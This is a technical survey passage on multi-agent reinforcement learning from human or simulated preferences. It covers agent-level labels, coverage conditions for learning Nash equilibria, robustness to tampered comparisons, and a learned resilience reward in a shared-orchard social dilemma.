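O-MAPL did better with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule's on 18 of the 19 StarCraft tasks. The rule is crude because expert teams sometimes play badly and medium teams sometimes play well. Even plain copying improved with GPT-4o's labels, which suggests that GPT-4o picked out better recordings. But *MisoDICE* (2025) describes language models' judgements as error-prone when many agents interact, and uses them only for a rough first ranking. It then trains O-MAPL on that ranking and ranks the recordings again by the rewards that O-MAPL's Q-function implies.

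### Asking about individual agents

When team labels don't identify who did well, one could ask the ranker about each agent. In *DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024), the ranker compares whole trajectories, as before, and also compares the contributions of different agents within one trajectory. In the warehouse, the ranker would say which recording was better and whether red or blue did more at each step. A language model made these comparisons in the StarCraft experiments. Kang and colleagues report that, in tasks where the ordinary reward is rare, DPM did much better than the methods they compared it with.

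Kou and colleagues calculate that DPM needs 2T · N(N − 1)/2 comparisons between agents for each pair of recordings with T steps and N agents. For five agents and 20 steps that is 400, which would be too many for most human rankers. The comparisons are also hard to interpret when agents have different jobs. If one unit heals and another fights, it may not make sense to ask which did more at a given moment.

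Kou and colleagues instead have the ranker give one team label per pair of recordings and then say, for each agent, in which recording that agent did better. The ranker compares each agent with itself rather than with other agents, so the agents can have different jobs, and five agents need only five agent labels for each pair.

### AMADPO

Kou and colleagues' method is called AMADPO, for agent-aware multi-agent direct preference optimization. It first trains a predictor, which gives a score to each agent's behaviour at each step. An agent's total score should predict its agent labels, and the agents' scores combined should predict the team labels. The loss has a part for each:

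loss = team loss + λ · agent loss

Both parts are Bradley-Terry losses with scores in place of rewards, and λ sets the weight of the agent labels. The predictor can then label recordings that no ranker has seen.

The policies don't train on these scores as rewards. Instead, AMADPO moves them towards the actions in the preferred recording and away from those in the other. Let dᵢ measure how far agent i's policy is from its actions in a recording. The method combines these distances into D = Σ ωᵢ · dᵢ and minimises

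− log [ exp(−D⁺) / (exp(−D⁺) + λₚ · exp(−D⁻)) ]

where D⁺ belongs to the preferred recording and D⁻ to the other, and λₚ controls how strongly the second one counts. The weights ωᵢ depend on the predictor's scores, so agents that did well in the preferred recording have more influence.

The same weights would do harm in the losing recording. Suppose three agents have scores of 0, 0 and 2 there. Ordinary weights would be about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so training would mostly make the third agent unlearn its good behaviour. AMADPO negates the scores, which gives weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so training pushes mainly against the two agents that did badly. The loss still pushes the third agent slightly away from what it did. The method therefore mostly protects good behaviour in a losing recording and doesn't directly encourage it, although Kou and colleagues describe it as learning from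 good agents in both recordings.

On one map, with the lower-quality recordings, reversing the weights raised the average score from 6.82 to 9.46, and on another it raised the score from 4.78 to 6.85.

Kou and colleagues trained StarCraft agents with standard methods, saved policies during training, and built teams in which some agents used better policies than others. Each data set had 500 labelled pairs and 3,000 unlabelled ones. A script produced the team labels from the true reward, and the agent labels by looking up which version of the agent had the better policy. A person watching the recordings wouldn't have that information, so these agent labels are probably more reliable than human ones would be.

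Averaged over 12 maps, each with two levels of recording quality, AMADPO scored 9.6. CPL, which also trains policies directly on preferences but doesn't weight the agents, scored 7.1. ICQ, an offline method with access to the true team reward, averaged 8.9, and AMADPO beat it in 19 of the 24 cases. This can happen because the true reward was also shared by the whole team, so it gave no direct information about which agents had done well.

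These results don't show how much of the gain comes from agent labels, because CPL lacks both the agent weights and the predictor that labels new recordings. Kou and colleagues also gave the agent labels to the methods that learn a reward first, and those still did badly. With the Transformer reward model, ICQ averaged only 4.6. A direct test would train AMADPO with and without agent labels and keep everything else the same. The labels also need a suitable model, since the two simplest predictors often gave poor agents above-average weights even after training on agent labels.

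### MAGPIE: a ranker for every agent

AMADPO still needs someone to judge the team as a whole. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) drop the team label in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*. Their method, MAGPIE, which Mu, Luan and Jia first presented in 2025, gives each agent its own ranker. The ranker sees two short recordings of the team and picks the one in which that agent did its job better, including its work with the others. Mu and colleagues argue that someone who has to judge attackers, defenders and supporters at once may become confused, while someone who follows a single role can give better answers.

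MAGPIE fits a separate reward rᵢ to each ranker's answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, then adds the rewards:

r = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

All the agents train on the sum of the learned rewards. The loss for each reward also includes a small penalty when a ranker prefers one recording but the sum is lower for it than for the other. The policies learn with QMIX, a standard algorithm that combines the agents' values so that a higher value for one agent never lowers the value for the team. The agents train together, and the rankers regularly compare new recordings, 300 pairs per agent each time. The program then uses the updated reward model to recalculate the rewards for past experience.

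Adding rewards learned from different rankers is risky, because the rewards may be on different scales. Suppose an action raises red's true reward by 1 and lowers blue's by 2, so the team loses 1. If red's ranker answers so consistently that red's learned reward is four times too large, while blue's is the correct size, the learned rewards add up to a gain of 4 − 2 = 2. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rewards match the true ones only up to a scale and a constant, but in their proof they assume the same scale for every agent. The penalty for disagreement may reduce the problem, but it doesn't correct the scale.

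With that assumption, they bound how far the trained team can be from a Nash equilibrium. If n agents are at an equilibrium under the learned rewards, and each learned reward is off by at most ε, then no agent can raise the true team reward by more than

2nε / (1 − γ)

by changing its policy alone. For three agents, with ε at 0.001 and γ at 0.99, this is 0.6. The error ε shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many.

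The proofs depend on even stronger assumptions about the rankers' preferences. Mu and colleagues assume that an agent's ranker prefers a change in that agent's policy exactly when the change raises the team's total reward. If so, agents that take turns making changes their own rankers prefer must eventually stop, since every change helps the team and the number of possible policies is finite. They stop at a Nash equilibrium, but it can be a poor one. For example, two hunters who both hunt hares may keep doing so because neither gains by going after the stag alone.

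Mu and colleagues also assume that if a change improves one agent's own reward, the others never lose more than that agent gains. This fails in the prisoner's dilemma if each ranker cares about one agent's payoff. If both agents are cooperating and one defects, the defector gains 2 (from 3 to 5) and its partner loses 3 (from 3 to 0). MAGPIE's guarantees therefore don't apply to this version of the dilemma, which would be the most interesting one here.

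### How much did separate rankers help?

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on versions of the three simple tasks that Huang and colleagues used, and on a simulated production line for mobile phones. A separate agent sets the speed of each of the line's three stages. Running a stage faster produces more phones but uses more energy and may overload the next stage. On all four tasks, MAGPIE's final results were close to those of QMIX with the true reward, although MAGPIE learned a little more slowly when agents had to spread out over several landmarks. In that task, its results also stayed close to QMIX's when the number of agents rose from three to six.

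All the rankings came from hand-written rules that already favoured a good deal of cooperation. For example, the rule for the first stage of the production line penalised overflow at the second stage, so an agent that slowed down to protect the next one ranked higher under its own rule. Mu and colleagues found that leaving out the penalty for disagreement hardly changed the results, and explain that their rules already ranked each agent by its contribution to the team.

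MAGPIE did better than two methods that learn from team labels, including the Transformer reward model, but the team labels in this test were deliberately poor. Whenever the agents' rankers disagreed about a pair of recordings, the program picked the team label at random, to imitate a person overwhelmed by information. If three rankers' answers were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would disagree on 75% of pairs. Real answers would probably agree more often in a cooperative task, but random labels could still explain much of MAGPIE's advantage. A person who could tell that a large gain for one agent outweighed a small loss for another would do better than this simulated ranker.

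### Feedback in phases

People can also name the agent that needs to change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, let people comment in ordinary language while a team is learning. They use Overcooked, a game in which agents prepare and deliver salads in a shared kitchen. Training stops at most five times for feedback, and each time it goes as follows:

1. A person watches videos of the current team and might comment that the red chef should fetch the onion.
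2. A language model works out which agents the comment applies to.
3. It chooses a ready-made reward formula and fills in the details. Here it would give the red chef a higher reward for being closer to the onion.
4. The agents continue training on the game's original reward plus the new one.

M3HF lowers the weight of older feedback and adjusts the weights according to how the team performs, so that bad feedback does less damage. Wang and colleagues report that it consistently beat the methods they compared it with.

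These comments solve much of the credit problem because the person says directly which agent should do what. They also give better information about a changing team than a set of rankings collected at the start. Once the red chef reliably fetches the onion, the person can comment on the blue chef next. But if the person has assigned the jobs, the division of labour is not emergent.

### Simulated rankers and shared goals

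Bui and colleagues state that no multi-agent preference data sets with human labels existed, so they made their own. Later work has mostly done the same. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns teams' end-of-run rewards into comparisons, using a language model in some tasks. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (2025) collects feedback on individual crewless boats that chase a target together, but the feedback comes from a language model because human feedback is difficult to use.

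We therefore don't know whether people can judge individual agents more accurately than teams. One boat might be easier to follow than ten, but judging whether it helped could require watching the other nine, since a boat that seems to do nothing may be blocking an escape route. One could test this by showing people the same recordings, asking for both team labels and agent labels, and training a team on each kind of label with the same amount of human time. The scripts in these studies answer every question without using any human time, so the results don't show which kind of label is the better use of a ranker's time.

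All the methods in this section also assume a team with a common goal. Even with separate rankers, MAGPIE trains every agent on the sum of the learned rewards, which removes the conflict of interest, much as the sum-of-payoffs ranker did in the prisoner's dilemma. Bui and colleagues say that tasks mixing cooperation and competition would need a different approach. If each agent trained only on the reward learned from its own ranker, the same agent labels could lead to conflict, and the comparisons would also have to cover cases where one agent deviates.

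## What comparisons must cover to find an equilibrium

Agents that share a goal can learn from comparisons of good and bad teamwork. If each agent has its own goal, the learner also needs to know what any one agent could gain by acting differently while the others act as before. Zhang and colleagues asked which recordings contain enough information to determine this, in a paper whose later version is titled *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

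In this setting, the learner gets a fixed set of trajectory pairs and can't act in the environment. Each pair comes with one label per agent. If the agents are red and blue, the labels for two warehouse runs, A and B, might be "A is better for red" and "B is better for blue". The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner never sees a reward. It has to find a Nash equilibrium whether the agents' interests align, conflict or partly align.

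### Three kinds of coverage

Coverage means which joint actions, in which states, the recordings contain often enough to learn from. Theorists distinguish three conditions:

- Single-policy coverage: the recordings contain everything that happens when all the agents follow some equilibrium.
- Unilateral coverage: they also contain everything that can happen when any one agent switches to another policy while the rest keep to the equilibrium.
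- Uniform coverage: they contain every joint action in every state. In models that describe states and actions by a list of features, enough variation in all the features will do.

In a game with a single move and an equilibrium without randomising, these conditions require recordings of the following numbers of joint actions:

| Game | Single-policy | Unilateral | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 2 actions each | 1 | 3 | 4 |
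| 2 agents, 5 actions each | 1 | 9 | 25 |
| 10 agents, 10 actions each | 1 | 91 | 10 billion |

Unilateral coverage is therefore achievable even for fairly large groups, at least when the game is short. In a longer game, the recordings must also include the states that a deviation leads to and what the other agents do in those states.

### Two games that look the same in the data

With a single agent and recorded rewards, single-policy coverage is often enough. A small example shows why it isn't enough for two. Red chooses top or bottom, blue chooses left or right, and whatever red gains, blue loses. The players are in one of two games, with these payoffs for red:

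| Joint action | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 0 | 0 |
| Top, right | 1 | −1 |
| Bottom, left | −1 | 1 |
| Bottom, right | 0 | 0 |

In Game 1, top always gives red 1 more than bottom does, and left always gives blue 1 more than right does, so top-left is the only equilibrium. In Game 2 the reverse holds, so the only equilibrium is bottom-right.

Suppose the recordings contain only top-left and bottom-right. They include the equilibrium of whichever game the players are in, so single-policy coverage holds. But each outcome gives both players a reward of 0 in either game, so each player's ranker picks each outcome half the time. Even a million comparisons would not show which game the players are in.

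The learner can't avoid the problem by randomising. If it has red play top with probability p and blue play left with probability q, the Nash gap is 2 − p − q in Game 1 and p + q in Game 2. The two gaps add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, and the largest possible gap is 2. Zhang and colleagues use a pair of matrix games to prove that single-policy coverage is inadequate in general.

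If the recordings of players at equilibrium were labeled, a learner could copy them, but in a longer game the copy may still have a large regret gap. Single-policy coverage gives the learner even less information, because it means only that an equilibrium is somewhere in the data.

Better feedback on the same recordings wouldn't help. *Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) describes a three-player game in which the learner sees noisy payoffs instead of preference labels. Player 1 has two actions but uses only one in the recordings. Switching to the other would give player 1 an average payoff of 0.50 in one version of the game and 0.55 in another, but the recordings have the same distribution in both. Any rule for telling the versions apart is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of them.

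### Why single deviations are enough

Suppose someone adds recordings of top-right and bottom-left in Game 1. Each differs from the equilibrium, top-left, by one player's action. Red's ranker prefers top-left to bottom-left in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a difference of 1 in red's reward. Blue's ranker prefers top-left to top-right just as often. The learner can conclude that neither player gains by deviating alone from top-left. It doesn't need a recording of bottom-right, because both players would have to deviate to reach it.

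The learner isn't told in advance which joint action is the equilibrium, so it must handle outcomes it has never seen, usually through pessimism. For each set of policies, it takes the highest plausible value of each agent's best deviation and subtracts the lowest plausible value that agent gets under those policies. The sum of these differences over agents is an upper bound on the Nash gap, and the learner picks the policies with the lowest bound.

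Suppose the learner has never seen bottom-right, has unlimited comparisons of the other three outcomes, and knows that every payoff lies between −1 and 1. The bound for top-left is 0. At bottom-right, red might be getting −1 and could get 1 by switching to top, a gain of 2. Blue might likewise gain 2 by switching to left, so the bound for bottom-right is 4. The learner therefore picks top-left.

By the same reasoning, whenever the data cover an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent, that equilibrium has a low bound. The learner will pick another policy only if its bound is at least as low. Zhang and colleagues prove that this unilateral coverage allows a learner to find an approximate Nash equilibrium from preference labels alone.

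When a learner sees rankings instead of payoffs, the rankers must also compare the right recordings with each other, because rankings only identify differences. If the data contained many recordings of top-left and bottom-left, but the rankers only compared recordings of the same kind, every answer would be equally likely to go either way, and the learner could not tell what the outcomes were worth to the players. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two coverage conditions. One concerns the differences between the trajectories in a pair, which the learner uses to estimate rewards. The other concerns the states and actions in the recordings, which it uses to estimate how the environment changes.

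In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, unilateral coverage would supply the retaliation missing from the recordings of reciprocating experts. Someone would have to make red defect while blue follows its usual policy, and record how blue responds. Red's ranker could then compare that run with uninterrupted cooperation. This is hard in practice because somebody has to know roughly what the equilibrium is, persuade one participant at a time to depart from it, and keep the others behaving normally.

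*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes unilateral coverage as the weakest sufficient condition in the worst case, so a weaker condition is unlikely to work for every game. Some games are easier than the worst case. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) studies a game between two policies whose answers a preference model compares. Under unilateral coverage, the data must include the best policy against every possible opponent, and the error bound depends on the opponent with the poorest coverage. The paper derives a bound that can use a different opponent with better coverage, with a penalty that depends on how much weaker that opponent is.

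### Finding out that deviations are missing

Learned models are commonly tested on held-out data, but this can miss the errors that matter for an equilibrium. Suppose red takes an action in 1% of the recordings and the model gets that action's payoff wrong. This hardly affects the average error over recorded play. If red then deviates to taking that action every time, the same squared error counts 100 times as much.

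Wang and colleagues propose SIRV, a method that tests deviations directly. It fits several payoff models that differ in how many agents' actions can jointly affect a payoff. It then computes a proposed solution from each model, lists every single-agent deviation from every solution, and uses separate data to estimate each model's error on the whole list. If some deviation leads to an outcome the recordings can't contain, or if the estimates are too imprecise, SIRV abstains. Otherwise it picks the simplest model whose worst error is close to the lowest.

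In simulations with three, five and eight players, SIRV abstained much more often when coverage was weak. In several families of games, a version with a fallback rule for those cases produced less exploitable solutions on average than the ordinary check, though it did worse in some individual games. The method needs recorded payoffs and the probability of each joint action at the time of recording. People's rankings provide neither, but one can still borrow the idea of listing the deviations first and checking whether any ranker has compared them.

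### From agent labels to trained policies

The method in the theory computes a bound for every possible joint policy, which is out of the question in any but tiny games. For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a pipeline that borrows its main ideas:

1. A neural network learns a separate reward for each agent from that agent's labels, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
2. An extra term in the loss discourages sudden changes in the reward from one step to the next.
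3. A model of the recorded behaviour estimates how common each action is in the data, and a penalty lowers the reward of rare actions.
4. The agents learn policies from the adjusted rewards with value decomposition, which builds the value of a joint action out of one value per agent.

The smoothing in step 2 addresses an ambiguity in the labels. A ranker judges a whole trajectory, so the labels say nothing direct about which step earned the reward. If a run of ten steps has a total of 10, a reward of 1 at every step fits as well as a reward of 10 at the end and 0 before. In outline, the new loss is

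loss = comparison loss + α · Σₜ (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ)²

where α sets the strength of the smoothing. The extra sum is 0 for the even rewards and 100 for the single large one, so the network learns the even version. Policies usually learn more easily from frequent small rewards than from one large reward at the end.

The penalty in step 3 is a practical form of pessimism. It works roughly like this:

adjusted reward = learned reward + β · log(how often the recorded agents took the action)

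With β = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for an action that the recorded agents took half the time and 6.9 for one they took once in a thousand times. Only a large error in the learned reward would make the rare action attractive.

Chen and colleagues give some theoretical support for a close relative of this penalty. They study two players with opposite interests, and penalise each for departing from a fixed reference policy π_ref. Against a given opponent, a player's best policy is then

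π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · exp(η · Q(s, a))

where Q is averaged over the opponent's actions and a larger η means a weaker penalty. If the reference takes an action 0.1% of the time and the learner wrongly values it 2 points above the rest, the new policy with η = 1 still takes it only 0.73% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that this is enough to make learning reliable without any explicit bounds on uncertainty, provided unilateral coverage holds. The error also shrinks in proportion to the number of recordings rather than its square root, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times the data instead of a hundred times.

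That guarantee covers only the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, which can differ from the original game's equilibrium if the reference policy is far from the original equilibrium. It also applies to a learner that sees noisy rewards rather than preferences.

The pipeline also trains the reward model and the policies in separate stages, a design that Bui and colleagues blame for unstable training.

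### Four mixtures of recordings

Zhang and colleagues tested the pipeline on three simple particle tasks and on Overcooked. In Spread, agents have to cover several landmarks; in Reference, each agent has to tell the other where to go; and in Tag, predators chase a prey. A program simulated the preferences. The agents learned from fixed data, so they could not see during training how their partners would respond to a new policy.

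The mixtures of recordings ranged from varied play to expert play alone. In Overcooked, the trained agents got these average returns:

| Recordings | Return |
|---|---|
| Diversified play | 238.9 |
| Experts, with unilateral deviations | 221.8 |
| Experts mixed with other play, but no unilateral deviations | 35.3 |
| Experts only | 3.4 |

Agents trained only on the best play available performed very poorly. Adding unilateral deviations to the training data raised their return to 93% of that achieved with the diversified data, as we would expect if these deviations supply most of the missing information.

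The result for experts alone may have an explanation other than the theory. Experts produce runs that are hard to tell apart, so comparisons between them reveal little about what makes a run good. A single agent learning from preferences would have the same difficulty. The drop from 221.8 to 35.3 is better evidence for the theory, because both mixtures include non-expert play. A stricter test would compare mixtures with the same spread of returns that differ only in whether one agent or several departed from the expert policy at once.

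Broader data gave better results except in Tag. The prey in Tag followed a fixed policy that Zhang and colleagues had trained beforehand, so the predators never faced an opponent that learned in response to them. This can't fully explain the exception, since Spread and Reference have no opponent and still fit the pattern.

The smoothing didn't help in every task either. Compared with α = 0, it improved results in Spread and Reference but not in Tag or Overcooked. This may be because the tasks give rewards differently. In Spread and Reference, the true reward depends largely on distances, which change gradually as the agents move. In Tag, predators score when they touch the prey, and in Overcooked, a team scores when it delivers a dish. Spreading such a reward evenly over the preceding steps credits a lot of behaviour that contributed nothing.

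### The theory's games and the tested games

The theorem applies to agents with any mixture of shared and conflicting interests, each with its own preference signal. The experiments keep these signals separate until the last stage, where training maximises the sum of the agents' rewards. Summing the rewards makes little difference when the agents share a goal, because the joint policy with the highest total reward is also a Nash equilibrium.

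When interests conflict, training agents on the sum of their learned rewards can lead them away from the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, if each ranker considers only their own player's payoff, a learner that follows the theory should find mutual defection, while agents trained on the sum of the two learned rewards would cooperate. The same labels therefore produce defection or cooperation depending on whether the training code sums the rewards, which the rankers do not decide.

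Most people would prefer the agents that cooperate, but those agents are stable only while one designer controls both. If red's owner retrained red on red's own labels, red would start to exploit blue.

None of the four tasks has two learning agents with competing rewards. Tag comes closest, but its prey doesn't learn, so for the predators it is part of the environment. A high return also doesn't establish that the agents are at an equilibrium, since it doesn't measure what one of them could gain by deviating. The experiments are good evidence that teams need varied recordings, but the claim that unilateral coverage is enough for rivals that learn from rankings still has only theoretical support.

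### When someone tampers with the comparisons

So far the rankers have been honest, though sometimes mistaken. Nika and colleagues instead consider an attacker who can read the whole data set and alter up to a fraction ε < 1/2 of the samples. Each sample is a pair of trajectories with one label per agent, and the attacker can change any part of it, including the agents' actions.

Such attacks need few false labels when coverage is thin. Suppose a data set has 1,000 comparisons, and only 20 of them compare red's equilibrium action with its alternative. Red's ranker prefers the equilibrium action in 15 of the 20, so the learner infers that it is worth about 1.1 more. An attacker who reverses 10 of those 15 answers changes only 1% of the data. The alternative now wins 15 to 5, and red appears to gain about 1.1 by deviating, which makes the equilibrium look unstable.

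When coverage is uniform, the defence has three stages:

1. It fits each agent's reward with a trimmed version of the usual method, which leaves out the comparisons that fit worst.
2. It keeps every reward function close to the fitted one, and from these computes a high estimate of each agent's best deviation and a low estimate of its current value.
3. It returns the joint policy with the smallest estimated Nash gap.

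With only unilateral coverage, rewards that fit the data about equally well can differ widely where recordings are scarce. The algorithm therefore searches for the plausible rewards that make the gap largest. The exact search direction depends on the unknown equilibrium, so the algorithm approximates that direction with the average difference between the two policies that produced the recordings.

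For n agents and m comparisons, the main terms of the bounds are as follows. The bounds for unilateral coverage also have terms that shrink as the program takes more optimisation steps.

| Coverage | Goal | Error from tampering | Error from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nash equilibrium | almost n · ε | n / √m |
| Unilateral | Nash equilibrium | n · √ε | n / √m |
| Unilateral | Coarse correlated equilibrium | n · √ε | n / √m |

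More comparisons reduce the values in the last column but not the one before it, if the attacker can still alter the same share of them. If that share falls from 1% to 0.01%, the tampering term falls by a factor of nearly 100 under uniform coverage but only 10 under unilateral coverage. Nika and colleagues leave open whether the square root in the unilateral case is unavoidable. The advantage of uniform coverage may also be smaller than the table suggests, because the full theorem includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps in the game and is at least 22,000 for ten steps.

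The threat model covers an outsider who gains control of part of the data, but not a ranker with a stake in the outcome. If red's ranker lies about most pairs to benefit red, most samples contain a false label even if blue's ranker is always honest. The guarantee then doesn't apply, because it requires the false samples to be a minority.

The two algorithms for Nash equilibria are impractical because both must minimise the estimated gap over all joint policies. Nika and colleagues therefore turn to coarse correlated equilibria, which an algorithm can approximate in quasi-polynomial time (slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential). In such an equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared signal, and no agent gains by deciding, before seeing the signal, to ignore it and do something else.

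A traffic light at the warehouse aisle could work this way. If it sends the red robot through half the time and the blue robot the other half, each averages 2.5. A robot that ignored the light would average 1.5, whether it always drove or always waited. The condition is weaker than it looks, because an agent has to accept or reject the signal as a whole. If the light instead tells the red robot to switch off in a tenth of all runs, for a payoff of 0, while the blue robot drives through, and splits the other runs evenly as before, the red robot still averages 2.25 by obeying and at most 1.55 by ignoring the light. This arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the red robot would get 2 instead of 0 in those runs if it waited.

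To find such an arrangement, the algorithm works backwards from the last step of the game. At each step, simulated agents use a no-regret method to shift repeatedly towards actions that would have served them better, and their average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. These agents adapt to each other, but only within the computation and using estimated rewards. When the real agents run, they need a common signal to follow, and robots from different owners may not have one.

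## A shared orchard: a reward learned from ranked group outcomes

In the experiments so far that learned rewards from rankings, the learning agents either shared a goal or trained on the sum of their rewards. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, kept some of the conflict between agents. They trained two agents together in an orchard where both want the same apples. Each agent's reward has a shared part, learned from rankings of how the group fared, and a private part for the apples it eats itself. The paper first appeared in January 2026 as *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*.

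The orchard is an 8 by 8 grid with a tree of 16 apples in the middle, and both agents can see the whole grid. Apples grow back at random, faster when more remain, and not at all once the last one is eaten. This is a social dilemma because an agent gains by eating an apple, but heavy picking slows or ends regrowth for both agents. The game is a simplified version of Commons Harvest, from a suite of multi-agent test games called Melting Pot.

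### The resilience score

The ranker is a formula. It scores cooperative resilience, a property that *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) defined and showed how to measure. Roughly, a group is resilient if it can withstand events that threaten its joint welfare and recover from them. The formula follows four indicators through a run:

- how much each agent has eaten so far
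- how many apples the orchard contains
- how evenly the agents have shared the apples, based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality
- how long the agents go between apples, called the hunger index

For each indicator, the formula compares a run with a disruption, such as a sudden loss of apples, to a run without one. Chacón Chamorro (2025), in *Resiliencia en sistemas multiagentes y la experiencia de un doctorado*, a set of slides, gives the calculation:

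F = (indicator's total from t₀ to t₁, disrupted run) / (same total, undisrupted run)

G = (indicator's total from t₁ to t₂, disrupted run) / (same total, undisrupted run)

score = (t₀ + F · (t₁ − t₀) + G · (t₂ − t₁)) / t₂

The disruption comes at t₀, the indicator is at its worst at t₁, and the recovery phase ends at t₂. Suppose apples vanish at step 500, the low point comes at step 600 and the run ends at step 1,000. If the orchard has half its usual apples between steps 500 and 600 and 80% of them from then on, the score is (500 + 50 + 320) / 1,000, or 0.87. (The paper prints F and G as integrals of the ratio, which would give two identical runs a score of 170.5 in this example. This is probably a misprint, since the reported averages are below 1.) The calculation makes sense only if a higher value of each indicator is better, so the slides plot equality and satiety instead of inequality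 and hunger.

A run's score is the harmonic mean of its indicators' scores. A single bad result lowers this mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. A run with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 has the same ordinary average as a run with 0.8 on everything, but its harmonic mean is 0.75, so it ranks lower. A group therefore can't make up for very unequal shares by eating a lot.

Chacón Chamorro reports earlier measurements in which groups trained by reinforcement learning scored between 0.78 and 1 when apples disappeared, while groups of language-model agents scored between 0.24 and 0.97. These scores measure how much a disruption harms a group relative to an undisrupted run, not how well the group fares overall. If the undisrupted run comes from the same agents, a group that eats two apples with or without a disruption gets the full score for consumption.

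### From 500 random runs to a reward

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues recorded 500 runs of 1,000 steps each, in which the agents moved at random. At step 500 of each run, the program removed apples with a fixed probability, always leaving at least one. It then ranked the runs by resilience score.

All the runs came from the same random policy, so the differences between them were due to luck. In a high-ranked run, the agents may have wandered away from the tree at the right time, or the disruption may have spared more apples. The agents never held back deliberately in any run. But the ranking can still show which states of the orchard tend to go with a good outcome, and a learner can then try to reach those states on purpose. As with T-REX, the aim is to do much better than the recorded runs.

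Five hundred runs make 124,750 pairs. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried three ways of choosing pairs for training: at random, by rank, and a mixture of the two. They also tried two kinds of loss. The probabilistic one is the Bradley-Terry loss. The margin loss requires the better run's total learned reward to exceed the other's by at least a set amount:

loss = Σ max(0, margin − (R(better run) − R(worse run)))

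The margin is either 1 for every pair or the difference between the two resilience scores. Suppose two runs score 0.8 and 0.5. The losses for this pair then depend as follows on how far the better run's total is ahead:

| Lead in learned reward | Margin of 1 | Margin of 0.3 | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |

The margin losses stop pushing once the lead is large enough, while the Bradley-Terry loss always favours a larger lead.

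The learned reward was a weighted sum of a few hand-designed features, a weighted sum of the raw state variables, or a neural network. The first form is the easiest to interpret. The margin loss has six variants, from two margins and three ways of choosing pairs, and the Bradley-Terry loss adds three more. Combining these nine variants with the three reward forms gives 27 configurations.

The learned reward, whatever its form, depends only on the state of the orchard, and both agents receive the same amount. Leaving an apple alone therefore affects the reward only by changing what the orchard looks like afterwards.

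### Adding each agent's own consumption

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues trained agents on the learned reward alone and on a hybrid that combines it with a reward for the agent's own consumption. The agents learned with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, over 500 episodes of 1,000 steps.

A high resilience score did not reliably identify useful agents. Several of the Bradley-Terry variants scored well because their agents were overly cautious, preserving the apples but gathering few. This is to be expected with a relative score, since agents that eat little have little to lose in a disruption. A reward for eating gives agents a reason to use the orchard as well as protect it.

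It also brings back the conflict. Both agents benefit equally when the orchard is full, but only one of them can eat a given apple. The prisoner's dilemma from earlier in the report shows the effect of such a mixture if each agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times a group reward. The group reward here is the sum of the payoffs minus the gap between them, which also favours high and equal results. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 + 6w and defecting earns 5, so cooperating is better if w is above 1/3. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1 + 2w, so defecting is better for any positive w. With w above 1/3, two such agents can sustain cooperation, and neither lets a defector exploit it. With w below 1/3, each agent defects whatever the other does, as it would without the group reward.

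The scale of the learned reward therefore matters in a hybrid, as it did when MAGPIE added rewards from different rankers, and the rankings don't determine how much the group's welfare should count against eating. Because a formula ranks outcomes consistently, doubling a learned reward that already orders every pair correctly always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. With a margin loss, doubling the reward has no further effect once the preferred outcome in every pair leads by at least the margin. This difference may be one reason some Bradley-Terry rewards made the agents too cautious, but testing that would require rescaling those rewards and retraining the agents.

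Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues looked for a configuration with high resilience, high total reward, few episodes in which the agents ate the last apple, and little variation between episodes. A hybrid with hand-made features and the margin loss performed best.

An earlier chart in Chacón Chamorro's slides illustrates how much the configuration matters. It gives the percentage of simulations in which the agents ate the last apple:

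| Form of the learned reward | Margin loss | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made features | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Raw state variables | 4.2 | 39.5 |
| Neural network | 8.8 | 12.2 |

Random agents did so in 59.8% of simulations, and agents with an ordinary reward for eating did so in 28.5%. Five of the six learned rewards made collapse much rarer, but the sixth made it more common than it was with no ranking. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suspect that the neural network and the raw-state version had too little data, because 500 runs are few for learning from the full state of the grid.

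### What the winning reward encourages

The hand-made version uses six features:

- the total number of apples left
- each agent's distance to its nearest apple (two features)
- the difference between those two distances
- the density of apples around each agent (two features)

The researchers chose the features and learned their weights from the rankings. The weights on being close to an apple and on having many apples nearby were strongly positive. The weight on the difference between the agents' distances was negative, so the reward is higher when both agents are about equally close to an apple. It is hard to interpret any single weight because the features overlap, since an agent surrounded by apples is also near one. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues warn against treating the weights as absolute measures of importance.

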